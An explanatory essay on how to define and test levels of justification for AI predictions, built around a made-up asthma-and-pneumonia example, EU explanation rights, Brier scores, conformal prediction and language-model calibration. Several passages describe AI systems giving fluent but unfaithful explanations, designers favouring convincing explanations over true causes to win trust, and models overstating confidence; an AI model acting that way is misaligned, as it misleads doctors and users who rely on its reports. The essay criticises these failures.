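# Levels of justification for AI predictions: how to define them and how to test them

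## What counts as justifying a prediction

An AI system's prediction is a statement, usually with a probability, about something the person receiving it does not yet know. "This patient has an 8% chance of dying of pneumonia" is a prediction, and so is "this scan shows a tumour" if the reader doesn't yet know whether it does. A justification is whatever the system offers as grounds for believing that its prediction is correct. Some systems give only a number. Others add a list of features that went along with the outcome in past cases, a diagram of what causes what, or a paragraph of explanation. A hospital that buys such a system has to decide which of these to require and then check whether the system provides it.

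### Reasons and causes

Someone who asks "why did the system predict that?" may want to know which facts about the patient and about pneumonia make 8% a sensible figure. Or they may want an account of the computation, meaning which inputs the system read and which rules or weights turned them into a number. Such an account can be true even if the prediction is badly supported. If a bug makes a program read the patient's room number as a risk score, "the score came from the room number" is an accurate account of the computation but gives no reason to believe the score. A justification can also be sound even though it played no part in producing the answer, as when a student guesses the answer to a problem and looks up the proof afterwards.

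*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, makes this distinction using a definition from *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (Biran and Cotton, 2017). On that definition, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system actually reached it. Miller gives the example of an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. When the user asks why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, the program replies that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks how it arrived at eight, the program replies that it counted the legs, and highlights them on the image. The first answer gives a fact about the animal, and the second gives a fact about the program. In this example the legs are a good reason for the decision and the program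 did count them, but a good reason for a decision is not guaranteed to match how the system reached it.

### From recited rules to justifications

The builders of expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from human specialists, encountered this difference in the 1970s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics. Its designers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations began as a debugging aid. A command named RULE displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. RULE later became WHY, which a user could type repeatedly to trace the reasoning from the current question up to the overall goal. A second command, HOW, led back down the other branches.

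Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host" and the user types WHY three times. The program prints a rule that connects the question to a weakened immune system, then a rule that connects a weakened immune system to steroid treatment, and finally a rule that counts steroid treatment as evidence that certain bacteria caused the patient's meningitis. These rules correctly report what the program was doing, but they don't explain why steroid treatment is evidence for those bacteria. Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Another MYCIN rule says not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but doesn't mention that the drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The program could do its job without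 this knowledge, so nobody had put it in. Clancey adds that physicians, too, very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the first generation of explanation systems as aiming to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words. Users wanted more than that. When MYCIN's designers reviewed its inadequate answers in 1979 and 1980, they traced much of the problem to missing "support knowledge", which explains why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. The 200 physicians they later surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

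William Swartout reached a similar conclusion at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that set doses of the heart drug digitalis. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud in informal trials, which he did not formally analyze. One user asked why the program was recommending a temporary reduction of the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could only translate its own steps into English. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* includes an example in which the program reports that it found a thyroid condition, added it to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps are bookkeeping. He compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without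 knowing what the baking powder is for.

Swartout's (1983) remedy was *XPLAIN*, a system that kept the missing knowledge. He defines justifications as explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its domain. In XPLAIN, a second program writes the dosing program from medical facts and treatment principles, and records each step of the derivation. When the dosing program requests the patient's potassium level and the user asks why, the system can use that record to answer. Low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which may lead to a dangerous arrhythmia. Digitalis has the same effect, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low. By design, the medical principle that supports a step is also what caused it to be included in the program. A model that learns its patterns from data leaves no such record. Work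 on justification still continued in machine learning. For instance, *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) used domain knowledge to generate written justifications for people with no training in the field.

### Four levels, and three kinds of question

A prediction can have four levels of justification. A bare assertion gives only the prediction, perhaps with a probability. Correlational support adds facts about the case that have accompanied the outcome in other cases. A causal model states what causes what, so a reader can derive the prediction from it and work out what would happen if somebody changed something. A natural-language explanation says why the prediction should be true. Other authors use different divisions. Clancey, for example, separates causal rules by how well science understands the process behind them. The four levels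 don't run strictly from worse to better, because a natural-language explanation may describe a good causal model or may have no basis at all.

Correlational support and a causal model differ in the kinds of questions each can be used to answer. The usual way to sort these questions is the three-rung Ladder of Causation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl set out with Dana Mackenzie. Miller adapts it to explanations.

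Association concerns what to expect after observing something else, such as how many patients die among those with asthma. Intervention concerns what happens when someone sets a variable to a value from outside, written do(X = x). For example, do(care = ordinary) means sending patients to an ordinary ward whatever the doctors would have chosen. The death rate under this intervention can differ from the rate among patients who were actually treated on an ordinary ward, because the doctors may have sent them there for looking fairly well. A counterfactual concerns one case that has already run its course, such as whether a patient who went to intensive care and lived would have died on an ordinary ward. Nobody can observe her under both kinds of care, so a counterfactual needs assumptions beyond anything in her records. Miller pairs the rungs with "what", "how" and "why" questions, and regards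 "why" as the hardest because answering it means undoing events that happened and simulating others in their place.

A written explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the prediction. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful or true. Swartout's example of canned text shows the difference. Canned text consists of sentences that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. If someone changes the code but not the sentences, the text may describe a step that the program no longer performs and remain just as plausible. Explanations translated directly from the code avoid this problem, but they are the ones with the baffling lists and factors. Miller also points out that if the designer mainly wants the user's trust, a convincing explanation that is less likely to be correct may serve that purpose better than the true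 cause. A user who wanted to understand the decision is then worse off without noticing.

### Asthma and pneumonia

These differences can affect medical decisions. In the mid-1990s, a research project in the United States tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the data was genuine. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that lowered their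 risk.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. Although they knew how to fix the asthma problem, they worried that a network might have learned other patterns like it, say for pregnant women, that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained a readable model on 9,847 of the patients, kept the rest for testing, and again found that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

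The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference text from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, presents it more cautiously, reporting that doctors on the project considered the rule and said intensive care was probably the reason for it. They also suggested that asthmatics pay more attention to their breathing and so get care sooner. The explanation that made the case famous was therefore a plausible, and probably good, expert interpretation of a correlation.

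In a simplified example based on that case, with made-up figures, a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. Its doctors sent 80% of the patients with asthma and 20% of the others to intensive care.

| Patients | Care | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| With asthma | Ordinary | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| With asthma | All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
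| Without asthma | Intensive | 1,800 | 72 | 4% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary | 7,200 | 864 | 12% |
| Without asthma | All | 9,000 | 936 | 10.4% |

Asthmatics die more often than other patients in both intensive care (5% against 4%) and ordinary care (20% against 12%), but less often overall (8% against 10.4%). This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because most asthmatics receive intensive care, where death rates are lower, while most other patients do not. A model whose only input is whether the patient has asthma will predict a lower risk for asthmatics, and its prediction is correct as a statement of association.

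A woman with asthma arrives with pneumonia, and the doctors have not yet decided where to treat her. At the level of bare assertion, the system outputs only "risk of death: 8%".

A prediction with correlational support also includes the fact that 80 of 1,000 earlier patients with asthma died, compared with 936 of 9,000 without it. These figures are correct, but a doctor in a hurry could still take them as grounds for keeping the patient out of intensive care, where her risk of death would be 5%, and putting her on an ordinary ward, where it is 20% according to the hospital's own records.

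A causal model would have three variables (asthma, care and death), with arrows from asthma to care, from asthma to death and from care to death. It would give her risk of death as 5% under do(care = intensive) and 20% under do(care = ordinary). Her overall predicted risk is the average of the two, weighted by how often the hospital gives each kind of care to patients like her (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%). Taking these two risks from the table assumes that the asthmatics in intensive care were otherwise similar to those on the ordinary wards, which is doubtful in a real hospital.

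A natural-language explanation might be: "Her risk is 8%, below the 10.4% of patients without asthma, because this hospital sends most asthmatics to intensive care. Asthma itself does not protect her, and on an ordinary ward her risk would be about 20%." But the system could equally well write: "Her risk is below average because people with asthma are used to managing breathing trouble, and their medication keeps the airways open." This second explanation reads smoothly and leads to the same 8%, but it presents asthma as an advantage, although asthmatics in the table do worse than the others in both kinds of care.

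Neither paragraph is faithful if the system behind it is the model with asthma as its only input. That model returned the death rate it had stored for "asthma", and intensive care played no part in the computation. The better paragraph therefore explains the hospital well but misdescribes how the model made its prediction, and a doctor reading it can't tell this from the text.

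## Defining the levels and choosing the one a use requires

A doctor can't tell from reading an explanation whether it misdescribes the model, so whoever buys the system has to address this when writing the requirements. The requirement "The system shall explain its predictions" is useless because any paragraph meets it. A usable requirement specifies what the system must output at each level and which observation would show that output to be wrong.

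### A specification for each level

The table does this for the four levels, with the pneumonia patients as the example.

| Level | What the system must output | The claim this makes | What would refute it | The stronger claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | An event, a deadline and a probability ("death within 30 days: 8%") | Of the patients who get this figure, about 8% die | A long run of such patients with a clearly different death rate | That some fact about this patient is a reason for the 8% |
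| Correlational support | The prediction, the features that go with it, the population, and the death counts with and without those features | In this population the features and the outcome go together as stated, and will do so in new patients from it | Counts that don't match the records, or a difference that vanishes in new patients | That changing a feature would change the outcome |
| Causal model | Variables, arrows, assumptions, and a probability for each intervention the user might make | If someone sets the variable, deaths occur at the stated rate | A trial, or an accident that resembles one, with a different death rate | That this patient would have fared differently, or that the system computed its prediction this way |
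| Explanation in natural language | Sentences that give the reasons, where they hold and where they fail, with the evidence for each | Whatever each sentence asserts | For each sentence, whatever would refute the same claim in figures | That these reasons produced the prediction |

A bare assertion can fail a test only if the hospital fixes the event, the deadline and the number of cases in advance. Suppose it follows 1,000 patients to whom the system gave an 8% risk of death. It should expect 80 deaths, and chance will commonly move the count by about nine either way. So 90 deaths would be no evidence against the system, while 130 would refute it. With only 50 patients, the expected count is 4, and 7 deaths would prove very little. One patient's death does not refute an 8% prediction, so arguing with a vendor about single predictions is pointless at this level.

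Correlational support adds counts from a specific population. "Asthma goes with a lower risk" is almost impossible to refute because it leaves out where and among whom. A statement of one hospital's death counts for patients with and without asthma can be tested by recounting the records, and again by comparing the counts with outcomes for the next thousand patients with asthma. Passing both tests wouldn't make the counts a safe guide to choosing a patient's ward.

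The causal model in the example puts an asthmatic's risk of death at 20% under do(care = ordinary). No hospital could ethically assign asthmatics to ordinary wards at random, but accidents sometimes come close to random assignment. Suppose the intensive care unit fills up, and 100 asthmatics whom the doctors would have sent there go to ordinary wards instead. The model predicts about 20 deaths, give or take four. If 35 die, that is strong evidence against the prediction. The model's arrows may still be right. A likely fault is the assumption that the asthmatics on ordinary wards had been as ill as those in intensive care, when the doctors had been sending the milder cases to ordinary wards. But a full unit may also mean overworked staff, which could itself raise the number of deaths, so the accident is a weaker test than a trial.

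The buyer has to check each claim in a natural-language explanation separately. In the better of the two explanations for the woman with asthma, the hospital's records are enough to verify the comparison of death rates and the claim that most asthmatics go to intensive care. They are not enough to verify that intensive care is the reason for the lower rate, that asthma itself doesn't protect her, or that her risk on an ordinary ward would be about 20%. Each of those three claims needs the kind of evidence that a causal model needs, although all the claims in the explanation read equally well.

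*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) recommends that AI systems used in science state what their evidence permits them to claim and, next to it, a stronger "non-claim" that the evidence doesn't permit. The last column of the table follows this recommendation. One of Li's examples is Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. The evidence permits the claim that some of these drugs acted against the cancer in particular laboratory cell lines. The non-claim is that the system discovered a clinically validated therapy.

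Li also separates a literal claim from the claim its presentation implies. A screen that displays "asthma: −2.4 points" in reassuring green is literally correct about the model's output, but a reader will take it to mean that asthma makes a patient safer. The non-claim therefore belongs on the screen, where the doctor will see it, as well as in the purchase contract. Li's framework is conceptual, so it remains open whether a printed non-claim changes what readers believe.

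### What the published scales grade

Several researchers have proposed scales of their own, and these don't all measure the same thing.

*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) sets out a scale from Level 0 to Level 4, modelled on the levels of driving automation. It places "explanation by authority", which is close to a bare assertion, towards the low end. An example is a parent answering "Because I said so" when a teenager asks why she can't go out tonight. A Level 1 system has an explicit representation of its explanation. Level 2 adds alternative explanations, Level 3 adds knowledge of the person receiving them, and Level 4 adds interaction.

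All four attributes concern how a system stores and delivers an explanation. A chatbot could attribute the asthmatics' low death rate to their medication, offer two other explanations when asked, adjust its wording for nurses and surgeons, and keep answering questions. It would reach Level 4 even though the hospital's own figures contradict its causal claim. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn readers not to infer that a system with dialogue is better than one without, but they also expect explanations at higher levels to be "better" on some measure. They mention that a causal explanation should let someone rebuild the chain of inference that led to the prediction, but their checklist doesn't require such a chain.

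Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) borrow the scale in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* from the study of animal behaviour. A vervet monkey that sees a snake may call out automatically, or it may call out because of a belief or desire. Similarly, a zero-order or "reactive" explanation describes how an AI system responded to its immediate inputs, and a first-order or "disposition" explanation adds the goals and beliefs behind that response. Social and cultural orders come above these. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a reactive explanation might be that it failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, and a disposition explanation might be that it was staying in the right-hand lane because its exit was near.

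These explanations describe the model's computation. Dazeley and colleagues point out that decision trees, regressions and most image classifiers have no goals beyond making their prediction, so asking about their motives is fairly meaningless. A pneumonia model of this type would stay at zero order no matter how good the medical evidence behind it was. Zero order covers a range of questions, including "which inputs mattered most?" and "would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?", and the second needs stronger evidence than a list of inputs that correlated with the output.

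The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes the kinds of explanation that come closest to the four levels. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. A correlational explanation tells Nora which of her features went along with the rejection, and a causal explanation tells her which of them caused it. An example-based explanation compares her with Aron, who had a very similar CV but had stayed longer in his jobs, and was hired. Kasirzadeh describes the hierarchy as an extension of Pearl's and adds two kinds that concern the design of the algorithm, such as what its makers chose to measure and what they set it to optimise. If the company defines a good employee as one who stays a long time, that choice is part of the reason Nora was rejected. In this scheme the kinds complement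 each other, and none is the single correct explanation.

Two years later, *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) moved counterfactual explanations from the example-based group to the causal group. This is an improvement, because finding a similar applicant who succeeded doesn't establish what would have happened to Nora.

In Kasirzadeh's examples, a causal explanation identifies what caused the algorithm's output. Suppose a technician takes the model whose only input is asthma and switches that entry from "yes" to "no", and the predicted risk rises from 8% to 10.4%. This intervention proves that the entry caused the lower figure, but it doesn't show whether asthma itself affects patients' risk. Kasirzadeh makes a related point about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that a model relied on. Such a map may indicate how the algorithm reached its prediction about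 Nora, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust that prediction.

Of these scales, only Li's grades how much a claim asserts about the world. It has seven steps, L0 to L6. At L0, the AI system has proposed a possible mechanism. The mechanism is supported by a model or simulation at L1, by a controlled experiment at L2, and by independent data or another laboratory at L3. At L4 the mechanism holds up under intervention, at L5 the regularity holds across many conditions, and at L6 the finding is fit for practical use. Li estimates that much of the evidence from AI systems in science lies around L1 to L3, while public statements about it tend towards L4 to L6. For example, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, did make target compounds, but the widely repeated claim that it had discovered 43 new materials needed further checks on what the compounds were and whether they were new.

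The order of the middle steps is open to doubt. Fifty hospitals could replicate the finding that asthmatics die less often of pneumonia without bringing it any closer to a causal claim. But one well-run trial could support a causal claim before anyone had replicated it. Li partly allows for this by listing reproducibility, causal identification and validity in other settings as separate dimensions of support, and by treating the ladder as a template that each field must adapt. A buyer would do better to specify the dimensions of support a use requires than to specify a single score.

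*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) splits every explanation into a hypothesis, which is a claim about what some part of a model does, and evidence that the claim is true. It doesn't rank explanations. "This part of the model creates a U-shaped risk curve over age" is a hypothesis. The evidence might be a derivation of the curve from the model's formula, or an experiment in which the curve disappears when somebody removes that part. By this standard, an attribution, which scores how much each input contributed, may serve as evidence but isn't an explanation until somebody states what it is evidence for.

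The split lets one explanation serve different readers. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by suppressing a raised heart rate, and a pharmacologist can check the clinical trials. Merry and colleagues require evidence only that the hypothesis is true of the model, and they state that a model can be explainable but wrong. A hospital could apply the same split to claims about patients, using evidence from patients, but it should name the method of checking. Merry and colleagues count a claim as verifiable if a method exists that the intended audience accepts as adequate, and an audience with low standards will accept poor methods.

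### Whether the levels form one ladder

The four levels, listed from bare assertion to natural language, seem to run from lowest to highest, and there is a fair case for putting natural language at the top. A sentence can state a mechanism ("the nurses notice failing breathing within minutes"), a scope ("at this hospital, with its present admission habits") and an exception ("unless the unit is full"). A causal model with three variables cannot represent any of these until somebody adds more variables.

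A reader can also ask follow-up questions about an explanation in words. Atakishiyev and colleagues recall a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why magnets repel each other. He replied that a proper answer depended on what the interviewer already knew, and that each answer could lead to more questions. A doctor can ask a good informant "why intensive care?" and then "what if there is no bed?", and get answers that no fixed diagram would give her.

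All this depends on the informant having the knowledge. A sentence can state a claim on any rung, from "patients with asthma die less often here" to "she would have died on an ordinary ward". A language model can write both with equal fluency after reading a table of death rates that supports only the first, and a theorem about Pearl's hierarchy shows that data on one rung almost never settle questions on the rung above. Human writers can also be tempted to claim more than their data support, so researchers have studied the wording of claims in papers on the inner workings of AI models.

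A strong claim can also come in an unhelpful form. A spreadsheet of death rates from a randomised trial may contain no sentences and still support a better decision than a well-written paragraph about asthmatics and their inhalers. A bare assertion can also be about an intervention. A system that outputs only "on an ordinary ward her risk would be 20%" has made a causal prediction without any backing.

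It therefore makes sense to grade the strength of the claim separately from its form. A single scale with language at the top would place the paragraph about inhalers above the spreadsheet, which is the mistake the buyer most needs to avoid. Separate grades make the specification longer, and the buyer can no longer just ask for "a Level 4 system". For each prediction, the buyer can write down which rung the claim is on, what evidence must support it, and in what form the reader should receive it. The specification still needs a separate row for natural language, because sentences that are true of the patients may misreport what produced the prediction.

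### Choosing the level by use

To choose a level, the buyer has to know what the recipient will do with the prediction, and in particular whether that action could change the predicted event.

If acting on the prediction couldn't change the outcome, the recipient only needs a forecast, and a bare assertion with a good track record may be enough. A planner who must estimate deaths among next year's 1,000 asthmatics can work with 8%, or 80 deaths, without knowing why. Similarly, staffing the wards for next week's pneumonia patients doesn't change how many arrive. The forecast of deaths holds only if the hospital keeps treating asthmatics as before. If it began sending only 20% of them to intensive care, their death rate would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%, or 170 deaths instead of 80. Where treatment may change, correlational support is worth asking for if it includes the conditions under which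 past patients were treated, so that the planner can compare those conditions with the new ones.

A doctor deciding where to treat a patient is trying to change the outcome, so she needs a causal model that includes the variable she is about to set. In the example, 50 of 1,000 asthmatics would die if all went to intensive care, and 200 would die if all went to ordinary wards. She can't choose between the two using the overall death rate of 8%. People can easily miss that a use has moved from forecasting an outcome to acting on it, as with the plan to send low-risk pneumonia patients home.

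Sometimes nobody can defend the assumptions that a causal model needs. Li calls the gap between a claim and its evidence "epistemic debt" and says that collecting more evidence or weakening the claim can remove it. The hospital can run a study. Until it has results, it can use the system only for planning and let doctors choose wards as they did before. It shouldn't accept a well-written paragraph in place of the missing evidence.

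Someone who wants to learn how a thing works needs a causal model and sentences that state the mechanism, and should also ask for rival explanations. The doctors on the pneumonia project had two explanations for the asthmatics' low death rate, intensive care and early treatment. If intensive care is what helps, asthmatics on ordinary wards should lose their advantage. If early treatment is what helps, asthmatics who arrive late should lose it, wherever the hospital puts them. In the made-up figures, asthmatics on ordinary wards do worse than the other patients there, which favours intensive care but doesn't exclude some benefit from arriving early. The alternative explanations on the checklist of Atakishiyev and colleagues matter a great deal for this use, provided each comes with a finding that would count against it.

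A person who wants to contest a decision may complain that the system used wrong data about her, that it did not follow the rule its operator describes, or that the rule is a poor guide to what she will do. For the first complaint she needs a list of the data, and for the second she needs a faithful account of the computation in words she can follow. The third requires at least correlational support, such as the payment records of other people with the same data. Contesting a decision is thus the only use for which an account of the computation is indispensable, and European law now sets many requirements for what that account must contain.

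### What EU law requires of an explanation

The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the CJEU's 2023 SCHUFA judgment, a credit score itself counts as such a decision when another company "draws strongly" on it.

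Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how her score was produced. The information she received also said her credit standing was very good, although the profiling had led to her being treated as unable to pay €10 a month. Another Austrian court later took this discrepancy as one of several clear signs that the information was factually wrong.

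That court appointed an expert to determine what information the firm had to give CK. The expert said it had to include, at a minimum, the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the firm should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's own, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check this information. The Austrian court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

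The CJEU held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law may not exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

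The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the requirement, which can be written in the same terms as the table. An adequate explanation for CK, with invented figures, might be: "Your score was 41 and the operator's minimum is 50. Your age and your address lowered it most. With an address in the neighbouring district it would have been 52." The claim is that the scoring program behaves this way. To test it, an authority changes the address, runs the program again and checks whether it returns 52. The non-claims are that people in CK's district pay their bills late, and that moving house would make CK a more reliable customer. According to Dazeley and colleagues, *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, British guidance from 2020, gives similar advice, including telling people which circumstances would have to change for the decision to change.

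The judgment also suggests separating the explanation from the material used to check it, much as a hypothesis is separate from its evidence. CK gets a short explanation that she can understand. If the firm claims secrecy, the authority or court gets the protected material and can check the explanation against it. The expert's list would work well as that material, even though the formula alone would be a poor explanation for CK.

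The right, as the CJEU interprets it here, concerns how a result was produced. CK can use it to learn that her address counted against her, but not whether address is related to paying phone bills. A firm could meet this requirement by describing a worthless scoring rule accurately and in plain language. The explanation would at least give her something specific to object to. A regulator or customer who wants to know whether the score is well supported also needs the payment records.

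The other legal source is the EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system of a type listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring and credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. A human official may have made the decision after seeing the system's output, so the explanation has to cover what the official did with it. "The system gave 41 and the official followed it without looking at the file" would be a relevant answer. Again, the article doesn't require proof that the prediction was a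 good one.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. An edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 86* from before this summer's amendments gives 2 August 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the law postpones the obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* adds that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that only the dates for individual obligations and certain categories of system change.

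On this reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Chapter III, section 1, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, has been postponed. A company could argue that no system formally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so the right doesn't yet cover any system. Others could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, an organisation that uses such a system would be prudent to have its explanations ready. CK's right under the GDPR applies either way.

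## Testing a bare assertion by its track record

A bare assertion such as "risk of death: 8%" comes with no supporting facts, so the only way to test it is to compare many such predictions with what happened.

Before anyone knows the outcomes, the tester writes down the questions, the deadlines and the rule for settling each answer, and collects the predictions. Otherwise a vendor can drop the questions that went badly, and a language model may have read the answers during training. She then applies a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. Next she checks calibration for all patients together and for groups she chose in advance. If the hospital changes its admission policy, she has to repeat the test, because the old record covers only the old policy.

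### The Brier score

The best-known proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of predictions, fᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A predicted 8% risk of death adds 0.08² = 0.0064 to the sum if the patient survives and 0.92² = 0.8464 if she dies. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

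If an event has a true chance p, a forecast of f has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p, so the rule is proper. A rule that uses the unsquared distance isn't proper. For a patient whose true risk of death is 8%, the expected distance is 0.147 for a forecast of 8% but 0.08 for a forecast of 0%, so a vendor paid by that rule would do best to predict that every such patient will survive.

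The Brier score also splits into three parts. Sort the patients into groups by the probability they received. Group k has nₖ patients, a forecast fₖ and an actual death rate dₖ, and d is the death rate of all patients together. Then:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − dₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(dₖ − d)² + d(1 − d)

The first term, reliability, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual death rates. Despite the name, lower is better, and a perfectly calibrated system scores zero. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate patients with different death rates. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on the patients, so no forecaster can change it.

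In the running example, 10.16% of the 10,000 pneumonia patients die. The table compares four ways of forecasting these deaths, with rounded figures.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.16% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.09128 | 0.09128 |
| 8% with asthma, 10.4% without | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.09128 | 0.09123 |
| 5% with asthma, 10.4% without | 0.00009 | 0.00005 | 0.09128 | 0.09132 |
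| Separate rates for asthma and ward (5%, 20%, 4%, 12%) | 0 | 0.00133 | 0.09128 | 0.08994 |

Three of the four are perfectly calibrated, including the one that gives every patient the same number, so calibration alone is a weak requirement. The model that uses asthma barely improves on the base rate, and chance could easily hide or reverse the gap in another 10,000 patients. Lowering the asthmatics' forecast to 5% makes the score worse than the base rate's. That figure is correct for asthmatics in intensive care but wrong for asthmatics as a whole, because a fifth of them go to ordinary wards.

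The 8% model passes every check so far. It would still mislead a hospital that used it to withhold intensive care from asthmatics, and the track record would show the mistake only after patients had died. Checking by subgroup could give an earlier warning. The model predicts 16 deaths among the 200 asthmatics on ordinary wards, but 40 died. It predicts 64 deaths among the 800 in intensive care, where 40 also died. The errors cancel out in the total, so the tester finds them only if she thinks to split the patients by ward.

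### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The hospital takes past patients who were not in the model's training data and gives each a misfit score, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It ranks the n scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new patient, the set includes every outcome whose misfit score would not exceed the cut-off.

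The guarantee holds however bad the model is, as long as the old and new patients are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new patient's score is then equally likely to land at any rank among the others, so it falls at or below the cut-off at least 90% of the time.

That is an average over all patients, so it can hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose the hospital applies the method to the 8% and 10.4% forecasts, using its 10,000 patients to set the cut-off, and asks for 89% coverage. The 8,984 survivors have the lowest misfit scores, and the cut-off falls among them, so every new patient gets the set "survives". That set is wrong for every patient who dies, but it is right for 89.84% of patients overall, which meets the 89% target.

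At a 90% target, the cut-off moves just past the survivors. Patients without asthma now get the set "survives or dies", which is always correct but useless. Asthmatics still get "survives", because the model assigns their deaths an even lower probability. Total coverage is 99.2%, well above the guarantee, and every miss is an asthmatic who died. The hospital can run the method separately to give each group its own guarantee, but predicting "survives" for every asthmatic would still meet a 90% target.

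Exchangeability fails if the hospital changes how it treats patients. If it sent only 20% of asthmatics to intensive care, the set "survives" would be right for 83% of all asthmatics instead of 92%.

### Confidence that a language model states in words

A language model can write "I'm 80% sure" or "very likely" the same way it writes any other text. The wording doesn't ensure that answers labeled "80% sure" are right 80% of the time. To score "very likely", the tester has to assign it a probability before the outcomes are known.

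Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, asked 12 language models for probabilities on 464 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. All the questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and the models received summaries of news articles on each question. The models were fairly well calibrated when they gave probabilities below 10%, but typically overconfident when they gave high ones. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave probabilities close to 100% for events that happened half the time. GPT-4.1's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies up to about 70% and much less accurate above that.

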